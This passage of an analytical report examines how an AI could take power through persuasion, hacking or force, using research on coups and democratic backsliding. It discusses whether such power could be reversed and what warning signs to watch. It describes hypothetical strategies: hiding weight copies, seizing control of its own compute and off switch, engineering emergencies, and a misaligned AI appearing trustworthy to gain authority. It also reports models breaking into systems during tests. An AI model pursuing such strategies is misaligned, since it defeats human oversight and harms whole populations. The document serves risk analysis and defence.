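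All these laws have legitimate uses, so it is hard to prove that a government is abusing them. When Russia made defamation a crime, for example, its officials could answer critics that Canada, Italy and the United States have criminal defamation laws too. Varol claims only that such methods are harder to detect than open repression.

### Resistance as a coordination problem

Someone who resists a government alone may lose a job or go to prison and will probably achieve nothing, but a million people who resist together are much safer and may bring the government down. Each person's best choice therefore depends on what they expect everyone else to do. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the defence of rights as this kind of coordination problem. Democracy is stable when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, which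 they will if they expect citizens to react together to violations.

According to *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (Clayton, 2022), Weingast's model requires citizens to agree on which rights are fundamental and on when somebody has violated them. A coup makes the second agreement much easier, because everybody sees the soldiers and knows that everybody else has seen them. Plotters try to counter this by making their success look inevitable, as the officers do in Forethought's scenario.

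In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Crowds gathered outside, and legislators climbed fences to get in and voted within hours to overturn the declaration. Yoon had said he was protecting the country's freedom and democracy, but people didn't need legal expertise to see that he was trying to seize power.

Small legal steps don't give such a clear signal. Clayton asked 2,914 Americans about a state legislature that passes a law letting it review vote counts and reject election results. About 65 per cent of those who read only this saw a threat to democracy. Other participants also read that the ruling party then lost an election, claimed on very little evidence that it had been rigged, and used the law to reject the result. In this group, 75 per cent saw a threat.

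That gap is smaller than one might expect, because most people were already worried by the law itself. Differences in private opinion may therefore explain only part of the difference in resistance. Suppose people will protest only if they expect at least half of the public to join them. If 65 per cent see a threat but each guesses that only 40 per cent do, nobody protests. Seeing tanks would correct that guess in a way that reading a clause in an election law would not.

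People who agree on the goal can also disagree about whether a particular step matters. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied 16 cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and concluded that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition. In Turkey's 2010 referendum, for example, the government put 26 constitutional amendments to the public as a single package. Somer and McCoy (2026) explain in *Alarm or Caution?* that most were uncontroversial democratic reforms, but several made it possible to pack the courts with loyalists.

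Some supporters of democracy saw the package as a serious threat and opposed it. Others thought the good amendments outweighed the bad ones and voted for it under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". A third group saw the threat but voted yes because they feared that a defeat would make the government more authoritarian. The package passed, and by 2014, after further legislation, the government had removed more than 3,000 judges within six months.

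### Ten small steps

The arithmetic of gradual change favours the person making the changes. Suppose people protest whenever a single change removes at least 10 per cent of the remaining safeguards against abuse of power, and a leader makes ten changes that each remove 5 per cent. The share of safeguards left is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The leader has removed 40 per cent of the safeguards in steps that were each below the 10 per cent threshold for protest. Removing the same 40 per cent at once would have been four times the threshold.

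This works only if people compare each change with the situation just before it. If they compared it with the original situation, they would protest at the third change, when the total loss passes 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). So resistance depends heavily on whether anybody keeps a record of the starting point and whether others trust it.

Real safeguards are not percentages, and some matter far more than others. The example also understates how hard late resistance is, because people resist by using those same safeguards. Protesters who first object at the tenth change will have weaker courts and fewer independent newspapers than they would have had at the start.

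### Why voters might let it happen

The example assumes that people are short-sighted. Several formal models show that backsliding can succeed even if they aren't.

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, assume that voters value democracy only because it lets them replace bad leaders with better ones. In each period, the leader can take a step that makes removal harder. If voters like the leader much more than any likely replacement, they knowingly let this happen, since they don't expect to need the power they are giving up. At the other extreme, leaders so unpopular that they will lose any fair contest have nothing to gain from allowing one. Democracy is safest when the leader's popularity falls between these extremes.

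Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, start from the opposite assumption, that voters strongly dislike authoritarian rule. In their model, voters can't tell whether a leader is an "ideologue", who wants a reform for the sake of policy, or a "closet autocrat", who wants the power that comes with it. Voters tolerate reform up to a limit, which is higher if they want policy to change and lower if they think closet autocrats are common. In one outcome, both kinds of leader propose the largest reform voters will accept, so voters can't learn from the proposal which kind they have. People who oppose authoritarianism can therefore put an autocrat in power and regret it later. A survey experiment in Poland supported the model.

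Grillo and Prato assume that voters judge leaders partly against expectations. An attack on democratic rules makes voters fear the worst, and if the leader then does something milder, their relief makes them more supportive. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* that stronger democratic values could, strangely, encourage such attacks, because a leader with fairly moderate aims can gain support by starting one and then backing down.

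These models make different assumptions about what voters want and know, and they don't all imply the same remedy. Better information would help the voters in Chiopris and colleagues' model, but not voters who understand exactly what their favourite leader is doing and approve of it.

### What voters do in experiments

Experiments suggest that many voters put their party ahead of democratic principles. Graham and Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom had taken undemocratic positions. Only a small fraction put democratic principles first, and voters with stronger party loyalties or more extreme policy views were less likely to do so. In *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?*, Jacob found that Polish voters disliked attacks on elections but did not change their vote because of them.

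Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, argues that experiments offering a single choice make voters look more passive than they are, because a voter who sees one suspicious act might reasonably wait for another before punishing the politician. Yeung therefore showed 4,234 Americans a series of six actions by a hypothetical governor who shared their party and policy views. After each action, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor.

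The order of the acts made a large difference at first. When the governor began with the mildest undemocratic act and escalated to the worst, 30 per cent voted for removal after the first act and 46 per cent had done so by the second. When the governor reversed the order, the figures were 52 and 68 per cent. This suggests that the strategy in Grillo and Prato's model is risky, because a leader may be removed before benefiting from backing down. However, Yeung did not design the experiment to test their model.

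However, starting small only delayed the punishment. By the sixth act, just over 80 per cent had voted for removal at least once, whichever order they saw the acts in, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw a governor do six controversial but democratic things.

That result is encouraging, but participants in the experiment could vote the governor out at every stage, whatever the governor had already done. A real leader could use the first few steps to weaken the means of removal, which is why delay is so dangerous. Participants also had no history with the governor, had no rival candidate to fear, and heard no excuses.

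It isn't clear how much the excuses would matter. In a further experiment by Clayton, people saw less of a threat when politicians justified a step as good for democracy. Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, found much weaker effects among 5,008 Americans and Poles. Their participants also read criticism from opponents and, in the American version, from an independent organisation. Many of the Americans couldn't remember the justification afterwards. Party loyalty clearly made people more tolerant of such steps in both countries.

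The experiments help separate three explanations for weak resistance: the steps are small, they are legal, or people like the person taking them. Yeung's results support the idea that small steps delay a reaction. But Bermeo notes that this kind of backsliding tends to happen where a majority already supports the leader, so some of what looks like a failure to resist is approval. An AI could quite easily copy the slow pace and the legal form, but it would have to win approval itself or rely on somebody who already has it.

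### How often each kind of seizure fails

The strength of the public reaction does not by itself determine whether a seizure of power succeeds. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose data Bermeo uses, counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed.

Backsliding often stalls too. Somer and McCoy counted 25 countries that had experienced it since 1990, and in 16 of them opponents had reversed it at least for a while. By April 2026, four of the 16 had returned to their original quality of democracy, although only Sri Lanka had stayed there for more than five years. Six had recently begun to recover, and six had started to recover and then slipped again. The other nine countries were still getting worse.

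*Why Democracies Survive* reports more optimistic findings. Between 1920 and 2019, democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. Wealth protected democracies, and so did competition between parties, even in poorer countries. These findings are compatible with the figures from Somer and McCoy, because a country can remain a democracy without recovering everything it lost.

These numbers don't show whether backsliding is more likely to succeed than a coup. Most coups succeed or fail within days, while backsliding can go on for decades. Lists of backsliders may also leave out countries where a court blocked the leader's first move.

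Like any slow takeover, backsliding also gives opponents time. Courts can hear cases, an election may come before the process is complete, and people can change their minds. In March 2025, the Democratic leader in the US Senate helped avoid a government shutdown, despite pressure from colleagues who saw the Trump administration as a threat to democracy. In January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, Democrats united behind the threat of a partial shutdown. Somer and McCoy attribute the change partly to a growing perception of threat. The killings were also a shocking public event, which gradual backsliding usually lacks.

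An opposition can misuse the time that a gradual seizure of power gives it. Some of Hugo Chávez's opponents in Venezuela tried a coup and a general strike in 2002 and 2003, and opposition parties boycotted the 2005 legislative elections. The boycott helped his party gain complete control of the legislature. People may also discount early warnings because the opposition has an obvious interest in giving them. In one of the models that Grillo and colleagues review, a readiness to protest can make democracy less stable because it encourages the opposition to raise false alarms, and a leader who expects protests anyway has less reason to respect democratic limits.

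### What an AI would have to borrow

None of these studies involves an AI, and the analogy is weak in that an AI, unlike a backsliding president, has not won an election and holds no office. Many voters treat whatever an elected leader does as democratic. Many people would also object to being ruled by a machine, however well it governed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people already consider a chatbot less acceptable than a human in political campaigning, a far smaller role.

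An AI would therefore have to borrow its legitimacy, and it has three plausible sources.

The AI could work through an elected leader who takes its advice. The leader would provide the office, the legal powers and the loyal party. If Bor and Mazepus are right, the party's loyalty would help the AI more than any justification it could write. But their participants only read short texts, and an AI could discuss the matter with each voter, which might be more persuasive.

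An AI that makes decisions through a political leader loses that power if the leader is voted out, dies or stops listening to it. It could also be exposed, and supporters who forgive a great deal in their leader might not forgive learning that an AI was making the decisions. The leader's party can protect the AI from suspicion among only part of the country, and the other parties have strong reasons to investigate.

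A ministry might let an AI draft decisions on welfare claims, then approve the routine ones, then handle appeals, then recommend which staff to promote. Each change could be an improvement, but if forty departments made such changes separately, there might be nobody tracking how much authority had been delegated to AI overall.

Legislators might agree to this for a reason described in another model that Grillo and colleagues review. They expect to want a more powerful executive in some future emergency, so they don't block an expansion now. Each expansion then becomes the starting point for the next. Legislators could reason the same way about an AI that might be useful in a crisis.

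Delegation can fail because whoever grants the authority can usually withdraw it. A court might rule that the law requires a human decision, or a new minister might cancel the contract. An AI that openly ignored such an order would give the clear signal that gradual methods are supposed to avoid. But unless a law or contract sets a date for review, nothing forces everyone to consider at the same time whether to keep an AI in its role, as a scheduled election does with a president.

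People might come to support an AI because it had run things well. Such an AI would resemble the popular leader described by Luo and Przeworski, whom voters prefer so strongly to the alternatives that they don't mind losing the ability to choose. It could be open about how much power it was gaining, and would only have to deceive people about what it would eventually do with that power.

One widely reported disaster could ruin the good record an AI had built over years, even if human officials had made worse mistakes. A rival AI might offer the same service, which would make the first one replaceable. People who are happy for an AI to run the trains may still not want it to choose the government.

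Chiopris and colleagues' model fits all three scenarios well, with a trustworthy AI in place of the ideologue and a misaligned AI that behaves well for now in place of the closet autocrat. If both asked for the same authority, people could not tell from the request which one they had. They could protect themselves by granting less authority to either, but would then lose some of the benefits of the trustworthy one. Rival companies might warn them, but a company that sells a competing AI has the same credibility problem as an opposition party.

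Distrust of machines could make resistance either easier or harder to organise. If nearly everyone agreed that no AI may command soldiers, everybody could see that the first AI to do so had broken the limit, which would meet both of Weingast's conditions. People currently agree much less about whether an AI may decide a welfare claim or choose which reports a minister reads, so they would find it harder to agree that an AI doing these things had broken a limit.

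### Could hacking or force look lawful?

A persuasion-led takeover can most easily look lawful, because someone with the right to grant power actually grants it. Cyber-led and weapons-led takeovers could imitate this to some extent.

An AI that was good at hacking could alter the count in a close election so that its preferred candidate won. The election and handover would look normal, and anyone who protested would look like a bad loser. If the winner obeyed the AI and nobody compared the result with paper ballots, this cyber-led takeover would look almost entirely lawful. Forged court orders or letters of appointment would be easier to expose, because the judge or minister who supposedly signed them could deny it.

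The law could also help an AI that secretly causes an emergency and then offers to manage it, as in the earlier worm example, because many constitutions give governments extra powers in a crisis. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Gratton and Lee in which voters accept an authoritarian leader if they think a serious threat is likely enough. The leader then censors information to keep the threat seeming likely. An AI that could shut down power stations or secretly release a disease wouldn't have to exaggerate the danger, and the legislature that voted for emergency powers would be acting legally and, given what it knew, sensibly.

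An AI that causes an emergency, such as blackouts, to justify taking power keeps its legal justification only as long as nobody finds out it was responsible. If investigators traced the blackouts to the AI, its opponents would also have something to unite around. Whether they could still stop it would depend on how much control it already had over the networks or the army.

Human coup-makers can make even open force look more respectable by claiming to defend democracy and promising elections, which Bermeo calls a promissory coup. Such coups made up 35 per cent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 per cent afterwards. Coup-makers or their favoured candidates won half of the later elections that Western observers rated acceptable. An AI with control of weapons could use a general to make the same claim and promise, and many people might wait for the election instead of resisting.

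Mass killing is much harder to disguise. A government that accepted U3's offer of vaccines in exchange for surrender could sign a treaty, pass it through parliament and tell its police to enforce it. The legal form might make officials more willing to cooperate, since the orders would come from their own ministers. But everyone would know why the ministers had signed, and U3 would have to rely on people being too frightened to resist.

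## Whether power gained by each route can be taken back

A government that surrendered to an AI out of fear would probably start looking for a way to reverse the surrender once it had the vaccines. Its chances depend on whether people can remove whoever holds power, restore the institutions that used to govern them, and undo the harm.

The Allied armies removed the Nazis from power completely, and with a lot of foreign help, West Germany had a working democracy again within about five years of the end of the Second World War. But nobody could bring back the millions of people the regime had murdered. Other countries were also able to send armies to end Nazi rule, whereas if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be nobody outside its control to do that.

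The scores below are rough judgements, from 0 (practically impossible) to 3 (fairly easy). The scores for institutions and harm apply only if people have managed to remove the AI.

| Situation | Removing the AI | Restoring institutions | Undoing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-led: the AI controls most important networks | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Weapons-led: governments have surrendered after an attack | 1 | 1 | 0 |
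| Persuasion-led: the AI still needs people's cooperation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuasion-led: the AI has since gained computers and armed forces of its own | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Why hacked systems usually come back

Power gained by hacking is fairly easy to take back because the effects of hacking rarely last. Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that cyberwar alone can't conquer a country and usually can't coerce one. In the Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, he compares it with the attack on Pearl Harbor, which gave Japan a temporary advantage but didn't force the United States to negotiate. A cyberattack gives the attacker even less time, because the victim can usually repair the damage quickly and then retaliate. Threatening a cyberattack is also difficult, because a hacker who proves that the attack would work shows the target how to prevent it.

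Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control supports the same conclusion. Hackers work secretly through other people's machines, so they can lose control when the owners notice. *A new and better quiet option* (Maschmeyer, 2023) distinguishes three strategies of subversion (manipulation, erosion and overthrow) and concludes that cyber operations can achieve only erosion. A hacked country still has its laws, and its judges and police could work on paper for a while, so restoring institutions scores 3.

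All this evidence comes from human hackers. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone*, argue that the limits are mostly human ones, and that an AI could keep several ways into each target and find new ones as defenders closed them. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. In a simple version of this idea, an AI disables a share *a* of the working systems each day and engineers repair a share *r* of the broken ones. The share that is broken at any time then settles at:

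a / (a + r)

If the AI disables 10 per cent of working systems each day and engineers repair 40 per cent of broken ones, a fifth of all systems will eventually be broken at any given time. If the AI disables 60 per cent a day, the share rises to three-fifths. Each failure is still temporary, but the country doesn't recover until the attack stops.

Something similar has happened on a small scale. In October 2021, a cyberattack disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's roughly 4,300 petrol stations. Iran had two years to improve its defences, but another attack in December 2023 disabled about 70 per cent of the stations. Bahrami and colleagues list both as Israeli operations and treat the second as evidence that hackers can strike the same target repeatedly. But Iran's government survived both attacks, which supports Gartzke's view that disruption alone doesn't transfer power.

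Some of the harm from hacking is permanent. Patients can die when a hospital loses power, and a company can lose records for good. In June 2025, attackers reportedly erased data at Iran's Bank Sepah. The next day, attackers sent $90 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex to addresses from which nobody can retrieve it.

Backups protect against this only if they don't all fail together. If three backups each had a 1 per cent chance of failing independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. That chance might be as high as 1 per cent if a single flaw could destroy them all. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, NotPetya wiped all but one copy of the data that managed access to Maersk's network in 2017. That copy survived because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline.

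Removing an AI is also harder than removing a human hacker. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. If an AI had hidden 1,000 copies and investigators had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding them all would be about 0.004 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). People might be able to take back their networks without finding every copy, because a copy on a forgotten disk has no power until somebody runs it, but they would still have to guard against the AI's return.

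Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that AI would also help defenders, but they think attackers have the advantage for now because they need only one way in. After a takeover, defenders could also enter a data centre and switch off the electricity. This would be extremely disruptive, but an AI that had taken power only by hacking couldn't physically stop them. This is the main reason removal scores 2 rather than 1.

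### Rule by force

The weapons route is the only one that scores 0 for undoing harm, because nobody can reverse deaths. Removing an AI that rules by force is more realistic, since many human rulers who took power by force have lost it.

*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu, 2024) cites figures for leaders between 1945 and 2015. About half of those who took power irregularly, for instance in a coup, also lost it irregularly (158 of 308), compared with 14.5 per cent of those who took office in the normal way. Leaders who came to power through a coup lasted about 5.4 years on average. They often have to share power with other plotters, and everyone has just seen that soldiers can remove a government.

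Regimes that come out of violent social revolutions, such as those in Russia, China and Cuba, tend to last much longer than other authoritarian regimes. There have been only about 20 since 1900, but 71 per cent of them lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. One explanation is that their radical policies provoked wars early on, and the regimes that survived came out with united leaders, loyal security forces and hardly any organised rivals.

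U3, the AI in Clymer's story, would have some of the same strengths. It wouldn't grow old, its copies might stay united, its robots would obey it, and its pathogens would have destroyed most rival organisations. But it would have only a few thousand robots at first, so it would still need human police and workers, who might change sides.

Some revolutionary regimes fell to foreign armies within a few years, including Hungary's in 1919, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979 and the Taliban's first government in 2001. Countries that had refused to surrender to U3 might overthrow it in the same way, but there would be none left to do so if every government had surrendered. Removal therefore scores only 1.

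Restoring institutions also scores 1, because a pathogen that killed most people would kill most judges, teachers and engineers. The score would be higher if the AI made threats without carrying them out. The Dutch and Norwegian governments returned within weeks of liberation in 1945, partly because they had survived in exile.

### Do people stay persuaded?

An AI that rules by persuasion loses its power if enough people change their minds. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in people's political opinions remained after a month. In their later experiments against human experts, 14 per cent remained after five to ten months.

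If the change in opinion kept fading at the rate of that first month, only about 1 per cent of it would be left after five months (0.4⁵). The later figure is much higher, which suggests that the fading slows and that a small part of the change lasts. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and participants.

Moral views may last longer than opinions about policies:

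- In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to change the moral judgements of about 50 people. On an index of how far they moved in the direction it wanted, they scored 0.107 higher than after a neutral conversation, and 0.128 higher two weeks later. The sample is too small to show that the effect really grew, but it clearly hadn't vanished.
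- *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested one AI that favoured following moral rules and another that favoured producing the best consequences, with about 60 people in each group. Two weeks later, the shift towards rules had partly faded but was still there, and the shift towards consequences had not detectably faded.

Two weeks is a short time, and opinions about policies might also have looked fairly stable if researchers had checked them that early.

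Fading also matters less if people keep talking to the AI. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of the total effect survives until the next one. The effect would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation (10/0.6) and 7 points just before the next. Repeated conversations would be easy to arrange for an assistant that people already consult, though a campaign that contacts strangers might struggle to arrange them.

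### When the deceit comes out

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In a takeover, some people who had changed their minds this way would defend their new belief even after learning that the AI had misled them. By then they may have told their friends, taken a job with the movement or quarrelled with their family over the belief. To change back, they would have to admit that they had been wrong twice, and they might lose the job.

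People who have been persuaded may also have found their own reasons for the belief. In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them invented scores. The psychologists then told the students that the scores meant nothing, but those who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than those who had received low scores did. They had probably thought of explanations for their supposed talent and still believed them after the correction.

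Correcting false beliefs can work, as it did in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, but those participants had only recently adopted their beliefs and had not built their careers or friendships around them.

Exposing the AI is also more likely to free people from a false claim than from an arrangement that benefits them. If the AI said that a minister took bribes and the evidence turns out to be fake, the accusation loses its basis. But suppose the AI argued correctly that it could run hospitals better than people do. Discovering that it secretly wanted power wouldn't make the hospitals any worse, so patients might reasonably want it to keep running them.

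People might rely on another AI to correct their false beliefs. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants judged claims much more accurately with an AI's help, but their accuracy without help declined over four weeks, perhaps partly because they were tired. If this happens generally, an AI could correct one false belief but leave its users less able to spot the next one on their own.

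### Democracies that recovered, and for how long

Human politics provides the best evidence on whether a society can take back power it gave away lawfully. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy, counted 99 periods of backsliding that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in about 80 per cent of them. This is much more pessimistic than the finding in *Why Democracies Survive*, probably in part because V-Dem counts only declines that eventually became substantial.

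But 46 per cent of the 99 cases reversed after a breakdown, on average within about five years of the start of the decline. Independent courts, fair elections and a united opposition helped. No democracy that had broken down returned to its previous level after more than ten years of decline, except possibly Bolivia, which was still recovering.

Regimes that last ten years may have been stronger from the start, so this doesn't prove that time itself makes recovery impossible. But a long-lasting regime has more time to replace judges and generals, and over time fewer people remember living under another system.

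Recoveries have also become less durable. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Before 1994, about 82 per cent of them kept their recovered level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, just over 10 per cent have. Those countries were Mali and Malawi, and both had ceased to be democracies by the sixth year.

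One reason is that a leader's appointees can outlast the leader. Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but the constitutional court it had filled with loyalists kept blocking the new government's reforms. The new government could follow the rules and make slow progress, or break them and weaken the rule of law it was trying to restore. Beliefs can outlast a leader too. Two years after Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidency, many Brazilians still believed his false claim that the election had been rigged.

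New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the 2021 election after promising to restore democracy, but reform stalled and his government became less tolerant of critics. Bianchi and colleagues see this as a common pattern.

An opposition that defeated an AI's political allies could face all these problems at once. It would inherit ministries that the AI ran and officials it had recommended. It might also find the AI very useful and decide to keep it, changing only a few of its instructions. Restoring institutions therefore scores 2 even when the AI is still easy to remove.

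Undoing the harm also scores 2. Many opinions would gradually return to what they were, and a new government could cancel most contracts and laws. But it couldn't recover the lost years or undo a war that the AI had persuaded the previous government to fight.

Power that looks lawful also tends to last longer. Zhu compared coup leaders with incumbents who used unconstitutional means to stay in office. The incumbents lasted about 10.8 years on average after extending their rule, twice as long as coup leaders. Their rule looked more legal, and they didn't have to rebuild the government. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because incumbents have already shown some ability to hold on to power. Even so, it suggests that lawful-looking power can be harder to reverse than power won by force, although lawful-looking power usually causes less harm at first.

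### The events that close the window

An AI that gains power through persuasion at first relies only on people's cooperation. While they still cooperate, it can secure its position by using their help to gain a source of power that would still work if they stopped.

The most important thing an AI could gain is control of the computers it runs on. As long as a company or government can switch the AI off, it depends on that organisation's trust. It no longer does once it has copied its weights to machines whose owners will keep running them even if the government orders them to stop, or once it manages the only systems that could shut it down. The decisive event might look like a routine technical decision, such as putting a government's data centres under a single AI administrator.

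Control of the armed forces could matter just as much, since soldiers or robots that obeyed the AI would not carry out an order to remove it. People could still take power back after an army bought its first robots, because human soldiers could defeat a small number of them. That would stop being possible once the remaining human soldiers could no longer win, or no longer believed they could.

Legal changes can protect an AI too. A legislature could require a two-thirds majority to dismiss it, give it a say in appointing judges, or ratify a treaty that makes switching it off a breach of international law. People can ignore such rules, so law is a weaker barrier than machines or soldiers. But law still influences whom police and officials obey during a dispute, because a president who tried to dismiss the AI unlawfully might appear to be attempting a coup.

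When a human ruler dies, others often get a chance to change direction. An AI that chose a president's successor would no longer depend on that president's loyalty. It might also help train and test its own replacement. Its owners could then retire it on schedule and install a model with the same goals.

These events can happen in any order, and one alone may not be enough to stop people from taking power back. Poland's voters removed a government that had captured the constitutional court, because elections still worked and the army stayed out of politics. An AI that controlled both its own computers and most of the armed forces would be much harder to remove, even if the law still allowed people to dismiss it.

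An AI's popularity is a poor guide to whether people can still remove it. Suppose 80 per cent of voters approve of an AI adviser, but a ministry can switch it off and human officials can do its work. It would be easier to remove than an AI with 30 per cent approval that runs the ministry's computers and directs its guards. An AI's election win may matter less than a contract, perhaps signed years later, that removes the last independent off switch.

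The chance to take power back can also disappear gradually. If nobody has run the tax system without AI for fifteen years, a government might still be able to remove the AI but not collect taxes the next day. It could retrain staff and rebuild the old systems, but ministers might never think it worth the cost.

### Goals that could outlast any government

Once the window for taking power back has closed, the route matters much less. An AI with its own computers and armed forces could keep power in the same way whether it had gained that power through persuasion, hacking or threats. Researchers call it "lock-in" when some group's goals or values become very difficult to change for a very long time.

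In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could make institutions far more stable than any in history. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors want different things. An AI's goals are stored as data, which it could copy exactly and keep in many places. Copies could check one another for errors, and an institution could consult an old copy about what its founders would have wanted. They think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

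*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a regime that saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. AI could also let people or countries make promises they couldn't later break, including promises to retaliate if attacked. A world government that used such methods might last an extremely long time because it would have no rival states.

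The argument needs some strong assumptions. Somebody has to know that the snapshot is loyal, which is hard to establish with today's models. The same model can also behave differently in a new situation, so perfect copies of its weights don't guarantee stable behaviour. The regime would also have to keep its factories and power stations running and avoid losing a war to a rival. But even a century would be long enough to be a disaster, since everyone who remembered the previous system would have died by then.

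Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be technically possible, and lock-in wouldn't necessarily involve a misaligned AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that if people had trained powerful AI in the 1960s, many would have seen no problem with building in moral views we now reject. Later generations might then have found those views much harder to change.

### What if nobody wants to go back?

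The strongest objection to this account is that an AI might make its power permanent by persuasion alone. If everyone believed the new order was better, nobody would try to reverse it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* considers a world in which people's beliefs depend almost entirely on which AI systems they use most.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) has a mathematical model of how a whole group could become stuck. Its agents try to estimate some fact and learn from one another's beliefs. The outcome changes at a threshold:

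(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

Here N is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much humans and AI trust each other. When the left-hand side was 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. When it was 1.1, the group settled on a false belief in all 15 simulations.

A population could lock itself into an error without force if an AI learns an opinion from people and repeats it to them, and they treat the repetition as new evidence. In the model, larger groups need less trust for this to happen. With 101 agents, the threshold is reached when people's trust in the AI and the AI's trust in people are both 0.1. With about a million, 0.001 is enough. These numbers don't correspond to any measured level of trust, and real people also learn from things an AI doesn't control, such as whether they can pay their rent. The model doesn't show how likely this kind of lock-in is.

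Calling the power of a well-loved AI ruler "reversible" could mean that people will probably take it back, or that they would succeed if they tried. The philosopher John Locke described a man who wakes up in a locked room with somebody he very much wants to talk to. He is happy to stay, but he isn't free to leave. A population that loves its AI ruler might be in the same position, and would find out only if it changed its mind. If the population could take the power back, that power would be reversible in the second sense even if nobody ever tried.

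The second meaning is more useful, because people often have good reasons for not wanting to go back. Hardly anyone wants to restore slavery, for example, but that doesn't suggest someone has taken away their freedom. Still, being able to go back is little use to people who can't find out that they can. For power to be meaningfully reversible, a person who came to doubt the AI would need to be able to check its claims without its help, tell others, and perhaps persuade a majority. The majority would then need a way to act.

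Evidence on persuasion gives some reason to think doubters would keep appearing. Most changes in political opinion fade, people have experiences that contradict what they were told, and children don't always adopt their parents' beliefs. AI can also make people more willing to reconsider. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI made people more intellectually humble, and among the 400 participants the effect was just as large 14 days later.

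A misaligned AI would have little reason to encourage people to reconsider their support for it. Even with 95 per cent of the public behind it, it might try to stop the other 5 per cent from publishing their doubts or using a rival AI. The majority might well approve, but if the AI succeeded, they would lose their best chance of changing their minds.

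## Warning signs that belong to each route

People can take power back from an AI only while they still have the means to, so they need warning signs that appear early enough to act on. A useful sign is also more likely to appear if the threat is real than if it isn't, and someone needs to decide in advance how to respond to it.

Because real plots are rare, even a fairly good warning sign will usually be a false alarm. It might justify a few phone calls, but not shutting down a hospital's computers. Investigators learn nothing from a sign that is equally common with and without a real threat, however alarming it looks.

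Real warning signs are often noticed late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four times Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. One break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

Deciding on a response can take months too, so it would be more useful to have the arguments about it before an incident. The "Swarm" of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July numbered about a thousand, according to *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). At the end of September, people were still arguing about what should follow. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a campaign group had just asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from other people's computers, and that senators were discussing whether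 developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but says the lawsuit has no merit.

### Able, willing or already trying

A warning sign can show that an AI is able to do something dangerous, that it is inclined to, or that it is already trying. Signs of capability usually come first, but they are weak evidence of hostility because every useful model has dangerous abilities. An attempt under way is much stronger evidence, but it may come too late to prevent harm, particularly if it involves a pathogen.

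The right response depends on the kind of sign. If a model has become more capable, its developer can strengthen the safeguards. If it seems inclined to cause harm, the developer can retrain it or restrict its use. If it has attempted to cause harm, the developer should cut off access at once and preserve the evidence.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models are willing to persuade, whereas most persuasion research has measured how well they can do it. The researchers asked models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should abduct people, and a separate model judged whether each model had tried. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried in about 30 per cent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. One category of topics, "undermining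 control", included persuading the user to give the AI full access to a computer system.

These models are old, and Google made a later version of Gemini 2.5 more than 50 percentage points less willing to attempt persuasion on extreme topics. The test also measures whether a model obeys a harmful request, which matters most for human misuse. A misaligned AI seeking power would try to persuade people without being asked.

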